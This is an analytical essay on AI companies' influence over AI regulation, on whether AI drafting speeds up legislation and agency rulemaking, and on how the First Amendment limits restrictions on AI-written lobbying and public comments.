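AI companies sell tools that make lobbying cheaper, and they also lobby on the rules that will bind them. They had good language models before anyone else, so if cheaper drafting already helps firms shape the law, the rules for AI are a sensible place to look for evidence.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts, four of them in Europe, included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The experts looked at a list of ways companies can influence policy and said which ones mattered for AI at the time.

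| Channel | Meaning | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Making the company's case directly to officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Relying on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
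| Media capture | Influencing what journalists publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favors to officials | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

The experts gave several examples of agenda-setting. Companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. They also published their own safety policies, which some experts thought had become the starting point for regulation. One expert said companies prefer to argue about technical details because they know the numbers better than anyone who disagrees with them.

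Other examples involved personal connections. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

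Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

The interviews show the tactics that informed people noticed, which may differ from the tactics that worked. Agenda-setting was mentioned fifteen times and donations four times, but this does not show that donations mattered less, because people who work on policy see more of the meetings than of the fundraising. Wei and colleagues also did not choose the experts at random, and they approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

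In a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. Attempts to shape the debate were again among the most common, and one of the most frequent arguments was that regulation stifles innovation. But Zeerak Talat, one of the researchers, acknowledged in the Scottish political magazine *Holyrood* that they could not show that these attempts caused citizens to lose influence.

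### Safety research as an argument against binding rules

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies also use safety research to steer regulation. One of their examples is evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. Several companies have promised to add safeguards if evaluations show that a model has reached a certain level of capability. These promises are reassuring only if the evaluations are reliable, and the companies describe them as rigorous.

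When governments considered binding rules, however, companies emphasized how new the science was. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, that this "nascency" was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had also called the science nascent in 2023 and urged governments to help it mature.

Both claims can be true, because a test may be good enough for a company to use with caution and still too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge object that the argument favors voluntary commitments, which the companies control, and that companies also fund much of the research that makes these commitments look scientific. They compare this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their money from the banks whose bonds they rated. They do not say that the companies' safety methods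 are useless.

According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, California's SB 1047 required only basic documentation and review from the largest companies, for a narrow class of advanced models, and large parts of the industry still fought it. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, though he may have had reasons other than the industry's opposition.

Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. But many independent programmers wanted the same exemption, so it is hard to say how much Google's request mattered.

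Companies' technical terms can also end up in official documents. Yew and Judge cite a document from the European Parliament's archive that says Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, "ensures" that the model follows constitutional rules. Edelman found something similar in employment cases, where judges accepted an employer's policy without checking whether it worked.

### What companies put in the public record

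If AI companies have more information than others, they might be expected to fill the public record with it. The AI-related comments that Tran and colleagues studied can be used to test this. The researchers started with 13,698 comments, removed near-duplicates and attachments shorter than two pages, and used a language model to extract the sources that the remaining comments cited.

Comments from governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments of the same length from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often. Businesses may therefore be leaving the legal arguments to their trade associations.

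Businesses were also no more likely than other organizations to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters made more than half of all self-citations, and of those, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give industry little informational advantage. This seems right about comments, but the experts in Wei's interviews worried more about what companies withhold, such as the contents of their training data. Counting citations can't detect whether companies are withholding information. The study also could not test whether better-sourced comments had more effect, because many of the proceedings were only requests for information or had not led to a rule.

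### Lobbyists and election money

Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023. Industry hired 85 percent of the 2023 lobbyists, but "industry" here includes any business with an interest in AI, so the figure overstates the share who worked for AI developers. In Brussels, 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry. Yew and Judge report that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

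Companies also used election money. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy" and work against those it considered hostile to technology. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such an announcement can influence officials before the firm spends anything, so campaign spending totals may understate the firm's influence.

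The newest of these figures is two years old, and they measure the size of the effort rather than its success. The forms filed under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act* also have no field for whether AI wrote the lobbyists' material.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

By 2026 Amodei was asking for binding rules. In June he called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

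*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out principles for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture."

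Sacks had already objected to the September essay. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline AI companies, without a system of government approval. He told CBS News that developers were responsible for making their products safe and that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic."

The charge of capture rests on Stigler's argument that established firms welcome rules that burden their competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies sometimes support regulation because a law requiring what they already do costs them little and forces competitors to match them. Amodei's November essay includes a section on steps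 that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. That fits the staffer's explanation, but one would also expect it from a company that believes in its own proposal.

The details of Anthropic's June proposal fit the charge less well. According to Quartz (2026), it covers only models trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earns more than 500 million dollars from AI or spends more than 1 billion on AI research. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold based on today's most advanced models will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. The revenue and spending test would exempt most of those firms. Anthropic also asks Congress to leave state laws in place unless the federal rules are at least as strict as the company's strongest proposals. A company that wanted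 light regulation would usually prefer a weak federal law that replaced stricter state ones.

So the proposal would probably do little to keep out startups. Its effect on the largest companies is harder to predict. If Anthropic and a competitor three months behind it both had to wait 75 days at the same point, the competitor would still be three months behind. A competitor that the law did not cover, such as a foreign one, would narrow the gap. Assessments would also take up a larger share of revenue at a company just above the threshold than at Anthropic.

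Knowing Amodei's motives would not settle the dispute, because a sincere proposal can still protect established firms. Seeing whether Anthropic slows down without asking for a law, as Sacks wants, would not reveal Amodei's motives, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors. A sincere executive and a selfish one would therefore both prefer a rule that binds everyone.

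What Anthropic's lobbyists request in private would be better evidence. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The charge of capture would become much more convincing if Anthropic asked Congress to lower the thresholds just as a smaller competitor approached them, or to let developers choose their own evaluators. It would look weak if Anthropic lobbied for tests that its own models might fail.

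Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that governments and industry should make sure evaluators have enough money and access. If the money came directly from the companies they test, evaluators would have the same incentives as the credit rating agencies. Once a law is in force, researchers could check whether the government has ever blocked a model from Anthropic and whether new companies still reach the frontier.

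For now, neither side can show capture, which requires rules or enforcement that persistently serve the industry. Wei and colleagues note that commentators on AI mostly use the word for rules that keep out competitors. They would also call it capture if companies that dislike testing defeated a law that would have protected the public. They add that some companies' accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

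Sacks's alternative would leave no approval agency to capture. Dickinson prefers general law, such as liability for harm, partly for this reason, and expects large technology companies to shape any rules written specially for them. But AI companies would be repeat players in liability lawsuits, with the advantages Galanter described. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, differs from both Sacks and Amodei in arguing that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

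### Whether cheap drafting made a difference

AI's ability to make drafting easier plays little part in any of this. Of the channels in Wei's interviews, it would help most with information overload, which only one expert brought up. That expert's example was the large number of industry comments on a voluntary AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute published the framework in January 2023, so companies probably wrote most of those comments before ChatGPT existed.

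The known episodes have simpler explanations. Microsoft hired someone who knew Schumer's office. Andreessen Horowitz had money to give to candidates. Companies could speak with authority about evaluations because they ran them. Amodei's essays drew replies from a presidential adviser and rival executives because he runs Anthropic, and the same text from an unknown writer would probably have gone unread.

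The number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, even though AI developers could draft text more cheaply than anyone else. This suggests that companies needed people with contacts and judgment more than they needed text. The increase is weak evidence about the present, because 2023's models were much worse at legal and political work than today's.

The clearest example of near-identical letters in the study by Tran and colleagues comes from the AI companies' opponents. An artist in the animation industry and the owner of a small business with entertainment clients used almost the same words to oppose special copyright exceptions for AI developers. Someone could have produced both comments from a template by changing a few phrases.

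AI drafting may still have mattered since 2024. The interviews took place too early to show this, and a company that used AI to prepare amendments for a friendly legislator would leave no sign of it in the public record. But money, expertise and access are enough to explain the cases researchers have documented.

Better drafting tools would also do little to reveal information that companies keep private. A congressional office could use Claude to write a bill about training data, but it would still not know what data Anthropic used to train Claude.

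## Whether drafting labor limits how fast law changes

AI can write a first draft of a bill or a rule in minutes. Officials still have to decide what the law should require, review the draft, vote on it if it is a bill, and often defend it in court. How much AI can speed up legal change depends on how much of the delay came from drafting.

### How long lawmaking takes

In 2024 the EPA lowered its annual limit for fine soot from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) points out that the agency took three years to change this one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. The EPA published its proposal in January 2023 and the final rule in March 2024, so more than half of the three years had passed before the public could comment. The lawsuits over the rule were still undecided in mid-June 2026, more than two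 years later.

Most rules attract far fewer comments and should move faster. But some of the waiting is fixed. Comment periods commonly last 30 to 60 days, the White House normally has up to 90 days to review the draft of a significant rule, and most rules can't take effect until 30 days after publication.

Writing takes up some of the time needed to make a rule. *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) argues that judge-made doctrines have encouraged agencies to put their whole justification in the preamble, and that preambles have grown much longer as a result. AI could save much of this labor.

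A shortage of drafts does not limit how many laws Congress passes. In 2023 and 2024, members introduced more than 15,000 bills and Congress enacted 274 laws, fewer than one for every 50 bills. Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing, and party leaders decide which get time on the floor.

State legislatures pass a much larger share of their bills. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's percentages imply that state legislatures considered about 1.3 million bills from 1995 to 2013 and enacted about 225,000, or roughly one in six. But many legislatures meet for only part of the year. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, so a bill that misses one session usually has to wait for the next, however quickly someone can redraft it.

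### What free drafting would save

Suppose the EPA needs 36 months for its leaf-blower rule, spends six of them drafting, and starts each step when the one before it ends. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Months now | With free drafting | With free comment analysis too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing engines and estimating costs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deciding what to require | 6 | 6 | 6 |
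| Drafting the proposal and final rule | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal and White House review | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Comment period | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Analyzing comments | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 30 | 26 |

Free drafting saves at most a sixth of the time. In general, if a step takes up a share $f$ of the total and AI makes it $s$ times faster, the process takes

$$1 - f + \frac{f}{s}$$

of its original time. With $f = 1/6$, even an infinitely fast drafter leaves five-sixths of the wait. If a lawsuit then lasts another two years, the saving falls to a tenth.

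Faster drafting matters more when the other steps are short. Suppose the EPA only wants to delay the limit, uses an interim final rule to skip the comment period, and needs ten months, six of them for drafting. If AI made drafting instant, the rule would take four months. AI should therefore speed up simple changes, such as delaying or repealing a rule, more than rules that need new evidence.

### More attempts at once

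Even if each law takes almost as long as before, governments could produce many more of them. Suppose an EPA office has enough drafters for ten rules a year and enough senior staff to review 20. If drafting took no staff time, the office could finish 20 rules a year, although each would still take 30 months. Better drafting tools wouldn't increase that number further until review also got faster.

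Lobbyists can also make more attempts. If a model bill on leaf blowers has a 15 percent chance in each state, a trade association can expect less than one law on average if it tries five states, and six if it tries 40. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the association would start with its most promising states and would need a sponsor in each new one. ALEC's asbestos bill reached 32 state legislatures without modern AI, so cheap drafting should make more difference to groups that could never afford lawyers to fit a bill to 40 legal codes.

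In Congress, one vote can enact hundreds of provisions. Legislators often attach unrelated measures to bills they have to pass, such as those that keep the government funded. Sanders and Schneier argue that because Congress passes so little, both legislators and lobbyists treat a major bill as a once-in-a-generation chance. AI could supply many more amendments, including microlegislation, without increasing the number of laws passed.

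Agencies can also change how a law works by publishing guidance on how they read it, which usually requires no vote or comment period. If the manufacturer asked the EPA what "at reasonable cost" means, an official could use AI to draft an answer that afternoon. Courts would not have to accept it, but other manufacturers would probably follow it to avoid trouble with the agency. Companies can sometimes change what a law means in practice through their own compliance programs, with no official involved.

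### What governments have done with AI

The most ambitious American plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. According to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*, a July 2025 presentation described a tool that would review about 200,000 federal regulations, and DOGE expected to mark about half for elimination. The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, which reproduces part of the Washington Post's report on the plan, adds that the tool had helped complete decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

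Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE claimed AI would save 93 percent of the labor. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment. At that speed, a person would review the soot rule's 700,000 comments in under two hours.

DOGE's figures cover decisions and drafts, not repeals in force. DOGE had expected to send a large number of repeals to the White House for review in the fall of 2025, but they had not appeared when Ascher and Lewis wrote. Thubron's article, *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, also describes errors in the tool's reading of the law. The missing repeals fit the idea that drafting was never the main limit, but they don't prove it, because the administration may have lost interest in the plan.

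The Department of Transportation has gone further with drafting. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the department planned to write rules with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. "We want good enough," he told staff, according to meeting notes. A presenter had earlier told employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. One employee recalled that in a demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would become law.

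Faster writing alone would not be enough to meet Zerzan's schedule. In the leaf-blower example, the EPA spends 16 months testing engines and deciding what to require before it starts to draft. An agency could go from idea to draft in 30 days only if it skipped most of that work or already knew what to require, as it might if a company had petitioned for a rule and supplied the evidence.

The department had already used AI to draft a rule for the FAA, but had not published it by the time of the report. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office, so fewer people would be available to check more drafts.

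Other agencies use AI for narrower tasks. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that finds regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. This could lead officials to treat comments as votes. In an early test, *AI-Generated Regulations* (Raso, 2025) compared an AI-written final rule with the one the Department of Transportation had issued. The AI gave too much weight to how many commenters took a position and too little to their evidence, though it did better at summarizing comments. Newer models write much better, but an agency could still steer one toward counting by asking it only who is for and against.

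*Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) provides some evidence of AI drafting in China. Atkinson and O'Bryan ran an AI detector on more than 3,000 public documents from ten Chinese and American sources. At China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules for generative AI, the detector flagged an average of 13 percent of each document's text in early 2026, up from almost none in 2021. The detector found no sign of AI writing in American *Federal Register* documents that mentioned AI.

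These results don't show that the Chinese regulator makes rules faster. The detector can't distinguish drafting from editing, and few independent tests have checked how well it works in Chinese. But Chinese regulators face much less risk that a court will strike down a rule, so the same saving in drafting time could speed up rulemaking more in China.

### Rules that nobody admits AI wrote

Ascher and Lewis, of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, argue that rules written by AI would be especially easy to challenge under the APA. A court could strike down a rule because the AI invented a fact or overlooked an important objection. This risk should shrink as models improve, and agency staff make such mistakes too.

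Ascher and Lewis's argument about human judgment does not depend on how good the models are. The APA lets an agency act only after it has considered the relevant material, and they think an official who merely approves an AI's output has not done so. They add that agencies have long had to explain the assumptions and methods behind the computer models they use. This is a plausible reading of the law, but courts would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

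Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that someone who wants to challenge a rule because AI wrote it must first know that AI wrote it (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Agencies do not say which rules they used AI for, and readers often can't tell. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, meaning they assume officials did their jobs properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise.

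Suppose an EPA official asks an AI to answer the neighbor's comment that the agency should test leaf blowers at full power, then signs the answer without reading it. The neighbor could challenge any error in the answer without knowing who made it, but if the answer is reasonable, she probably couldn't show that no person at the EPA considered her point.

Even before AI, the public often didn't know who wrote a rule. Dooling notes that staff, contractors or outside interests may have supplied the wording. She and Rachel Augustine Potter had already warned in *Regulatory Body Shops* that relying on contractors can create conflicts of interest and leave an agency less able to write its own rules, though some agencies lack the staff to do without contractors. An agency that relies on AI could lose that ability too, and a lobbyist's text would be even harder to trace after an AI had reworded it.

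Evidence of AI use, such as an official's prompts, may also be gone by the time anyone sues. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies that they need not keep records of AI use for "personal convenience", according to Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that the guidance sets no single rule for every case.

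During the comment period on a proposed rule, commenters can ask whether the agency used AI. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher describes how his group asked the federal personnel office this about a proposed rule on civil servants. The group also asked for any prompts and outputs, and whether outsiders had been involved. Ascher thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned answer to a comment that argues for disclosure, but the agency could still refuse to disclose. A challenger might start with an AI detector, though it can't show whether an official thought about the text.

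An essay on the law blog Notice & Comment suggests that the Administrative Procedure Act may have relied too much on writing as a sign of thought. Someone used to have to read a comment to write a detailed reply to it, and now that may not be necessary. But the essay also discusses evidence that officials become attached to a proposal after months of work and resist changing it. AI drafting could reduce that resistance, since an agency would lose less work by starting again.

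### More complex laws or a busier government

In January 2025, Sanders and Schneier predicted that AI would lead Congress to write more complex laws. They cited a study of laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, which measured complexity by how precisely Congress divided responsibility among agencies and officials. Major laws were 65 percent more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the White House than when one party controlled both. A Congress that distrusts the president has reason to leave less to the president's agencies. Congress also has reason to leave them less because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

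AI would let legislators act on these incentives, because it can supply detail on subjects that no one in their office understands. Sanders and Schneier concede that legislators also like vague laws, which let them leave the hard decisions to someone else. We can also infer little about speed from their forecast, because Congress could pass the same number of laws at the same pace, each with many more provisions. Floor time in Congress is so scarce that AI seems more likely to lead to longer laws than to more laws.

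In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) expects AI to bring more agency activity without much improvement. He argues that officials whose incentives stay the same will use it to produce better-looking justifications for what they already wanted to do. Public comments could also stop being a useful source of information for them. In a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, almost all of 52 program offices said comments had led to some substantive change in their final rules. As with letters to legislators, Broughel thinks the effort of writing a technical comment suggested that its sender had something at stake and something worth saying.

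He compares what happens next to the used-car market in George Akerlof's theory. When buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. If officials can't tell an informed comment from an imitation, they may discount both, and people with real information may stop sending it. This seems most likely for claims that an agency can't check. The EPA can repeat a neighbor's exhaust test, so a good measurement should still count even if every comment sounds expert.

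Broughel was responding to an essay by Nicholas Caputo, who also argues in a law article that AI can make government more effective and easier to understand. In a note published with Broughel's response, Caputo agreed that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly. For example, a judge could use AI to check whether the EPA's 200 pages on soot support its conclusion, not just whether the agency answered each objection.

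Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file for each AI system they use in a decision, recording the system's purpose, test results and versions. Under his proposal, courts would give more deference to agencies that had audited their systems. The file would solve part of Dooling's problem, because challengers would know that the agency had used AI. But agencies have little reason to create such files until a court or Congress requires them. Caputo also says that groups that benefit from existing procedures resist reform, as tax software companies did when they lobbied against simpler ways to file taxes. Broughel's prediction seems more likely in the near term, because Caputo's depends on reforms that have yet to happen.

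### Where the delay goes next

When drafting no longer limits how fast law changes, officials' attention often does. *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that AI-written replies are flooding agencies that ask companies about possible purchases. A Transportation Department official described a government-wide effort to deal with them. Agencies can use AI to sort and summarize the replies, as some already do with public comments, so reading may not slow them for long.

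The Economist has warned that AI-written complaints are "breaking the British state" and that AI will soon draft appeals as well as a first-class lawyer. *The downside of robot solutionism* (Farrell, 2026) compares the magazine's reasoning to that of a comic-book character who solves complex problems with even more complicated solutions. If both sides automate, the exchange could continue for many rounds, and the volume of text can keep growing even if officials read no more of it than before.

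Votes are harder to automate than drafting, because AI can explain a bill to a legislator but can't create a majority for it. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, Skerry similarly argues that corporate and political opposition is the largest obstacle to finishing agency rules. If so, faster drafting will do little to speed up a strict leaf-blower limit that manufacturers are fighting. It could do more to speed up a repeal they support, although environmental groups might sue.

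Courts are a different kind of bottleneck, because a new rule usually takes effect while a lawsuit is pending unless a judge suspends it. If agencies issued twice as many rules and judges worked no faster, more rules would be in force without court review. This would benefit whoever wanted those rules, just as oil and gas operators benefited from the extra months they gained under the EPA's interim methane rule. Judges could catch up by using AI to examine the record, though they would still have to decide each case themselves.

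Enough automation could also shorten the agency's reading and reviewing. If AI also eliminated the eight months of review in the leaf-blower example, the rule would still take 18 months, for testing engines, deciding what to require and waiting for comments. The EPA could save another ten months by accepting the manufacturer's test results instead of running its own tests.

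## What the right to petition allows governments to restrict

AI lets people send officials far more text than they can read, so some governments want to limit it. In the United States, those limits must comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech and "the right of the people ... to petition the Government for a redress of grievances" and binds states and cities as well as Congress. Petitioning includes nearly everything the leaf-blower manufacturer has done, from lobbying a senator to suing the EPA.

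How strictly judges test a limit depends on what it restricts. A law that singles out speech for its content usually faces strict scrutiny. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses. A rule that applies regardless of content, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume in a park, faces an intermediate test. It must serve a significant interest, avoid burdening much more speech than necessary, and leave people other good ways to be heard. Disclosure requirements generally face "exacting scrutiny", under which the disclosure must be substantially related to a sufficiently important interest.

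### Lobbying to hurt a competitor

The U.S. Supreme Court protected even selfish and deceptive lobbying from antitrust law in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). Railroads had hired a public relations firm to campaign against truckers, and the firm made its material look like the spontaneous views of independent citizens, a tactic now called astroturfing. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, and lost.

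In *Noerr*, the Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even if a company only wants to destroy a competitor. Justice Black reasoned that representatives need to know what people want, and that people who hope to profit probably supply much of the information governments use. The manufacturer's burn tests are a good example of such information. Black called the deception in *Noerr* "reprehensible" but irrelevant to the Sherman Act. The Court was interpreting a statute, so the decision does not establish a constitutional right to astroturf.

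The Court applied the same rule in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). A small coal company alleged that the miners' union and large coal companies had lobbied the Labor Department for a high minimum wage to drive small mines out of business. The Court held that antitrust law did not forbid such lobbying, whatever its purpose. A leaf-blower company could likewise lobby for a strict exhaust limit because its competitors could not meet it.

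But antitrust law does apply when the petition is a "sham". In *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), trucking companies allegedly opposed nearly every application by their competitors for operating rights, regardless of the merits, and paid for this from a common fund. The Court held that the right to petition extends to agencies and courts, but that a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims could violate antitrust law if it kept competitors from using those agencies and courts.

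AI makes such a campaign cheaper and perhaps harder to punish. In 1993 the Court added that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect it to succeed. AI could write a hundred objections to a competitor's cleaner engine, each just plausible enough to pass that test. Some appeals courts look at the whole pattern of filings instead, which would make this strategy riskier.

The 1972 decision also distinguished politics, where antitrust law tolerates misrepresentation, from adjudication, where it does not. Southern California's vote on gas heaters looks like politics because the board was considering a general rule. Ohio's decision on one solar farm's permit looks more like adjudication. Federal rulemaking has features of both, so it is uncertain how a court would treat false comments there.

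### Banning or labeling AI-written text

Companies have free speech rights as well as petition rights. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending 5–4, holding that the government may not suppress political speech merely because the speaker is a corporation. This reasoning would probably also protect a company's letter to a senator.

If Congress banned AI-written lobbying, the government would argue for intermediate scrutiny, because the ban would restrict a tool and not a message. Opponents would argue for strict scrutiny, on the ground that the ban would block political speech altogether. The ban would probably fail either test, because it would stop a neighbor from using AI to turn her exhaust readings into a clear comment, even though narrower laws could deal with fraud and mass filings. The government would have a stronger case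 for restricting an AI agent that files comments nobody has asked for or read. AI developers could refuse such work without raising a constitutional question, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

Officials have much more freedom to ignore AI-written text than to ban it. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), twenty non-union instructors challenged a state law that limited colleges' official policy discussions to representatives chosen by the faculty union. They lost six to three. Justice O'Connor wrote that nothing in the First Amendment requires policymakers to listen or respond. She added that government would probably "grind to a halt" if courts had to decide whose voices it must hear.

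A senator can therefore throw away every letter that looks AI-written. The EPA can't do this with comments on a proposed rule, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to consider relevant material, and a good point is relevant even if AI wrote it. Congress could amend that statute, but someone who relies on AI because of a disability might still object that the agency had opened the process to everyone else. O'Connor distinguished the Minnesota case from an earlier one in which a school board had opened its meetings to the public but barred some teachers from speaking.

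Requiring people to label AI-written submissions would be less drastic than a ban, but compelling speech can also violate the First Amendment. A court might apply exacting scrutiny, as it does to other disclosure requirements, or strict scrutiny, because the law would dictate part of a political message. Judges have already blocked AB 2839, a California law against deceptively altered election material (mentioned in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159*, 2026). One judge objected that the required label could fill the whole screen of a parody video.

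The government would also have trouble explaining what the label is for. The label wouldn't help the EPA find out whether a muffler burns hands or whether the person named on a comment agreed to send it. If most professional comments soon involve AI, most would carry the label. People would also disagree about how much editing makes a text AI-written, and the agency could rarely check. Sanders and Schneier point out in their Schneier on Security essay that lobbyists will revise what AI produces, so readers won't be able to tell from the final text how it was made.

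### Naming who pays

Of all restrictions on AI-assisted lobbying, a duty to disclose who pays has the strongest support in case law. The leading case is *United States v. Harriss* (1954). Prosecutors accused several people of failing to file reports required by a 1946 law when they tried to raise farm prices through paid contacts with members of Congress and a letter-writing campaign. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to three, but read it to cover only people who collected money, had influencing legislation as a main purpose, and intended to do so through direct communication with Congress. The Court counted an "artificially stimulated letter campaign" as direct communication.

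Chief Justice Warren reasoned that legislators could not investigate on their own every pressure they faced. Congress had banned none of these pressures and wanted to know only "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much." The same law barred convicted lobbyists from lobbying for three years, but the Court did not decide whether Congress could do that.

Justice Douglas dissented because he thought the law too vague. He doubted that Congress could make people register before they wrote a letter or gave a speech about legislation. But he accepted that Congress might require disclosure of who is behind people who claim to represent the public while working for a special interest.

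*Citizens United* strengthened the case for disclosure. Eight of the nine justices upheld rules that made groups identify themselves in election advertisements and report their spending. The majority cited *Harriss* to show that the government can require disclosure of an activity it may not ban.

A law could therefore probably require a company like CiviClick to name the client behind 20,000 emails. The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not generally treat appeals to the public as lobbying, although some states do. It is less certain whether a law could also require an advocacy group to name its donors. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state, because the state collected far more names than it needed to investigate fraud. A rule limited to whoever paid for a particular campaign would be easier to defend, though groups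 whose members face threats might still win an exemption.

### Identity checks

Requiring individuals to give their names is riskier. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them unsigned. The state fined her 100 dollars under a law that required the issuer's name and address, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the fine in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), holding that preventing fraud did not justify banning all anonymous leaflets. It again used the term "exacting scrutiny", but this time it required the law to be narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest, a much stricter test than the one for campaign spending reports.

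*McIntyre* and *Harriss* are compatible because a paid lobbyist with access to a legislator can create an appearance of corruption that a woman handing out leaflets does not. A neighbor who comments on leaf blowers is much more like McIntyre than like a lobbyist. But McIntyre was writing to voters, while the neighbor is writing to an agency that wants to know whether she is a real person.

The Court came closer to this situation in *Doe v. Reed* (2010), which concerned people who had signed a petition to put a Washington state law to a public vote. It held that the state could generally publish their names, partly because this helped expose forged signatures. The government has a weaker reason to publish a commenter's name, because a comment doesn't count toward a legal threshold as each of those signatures did.

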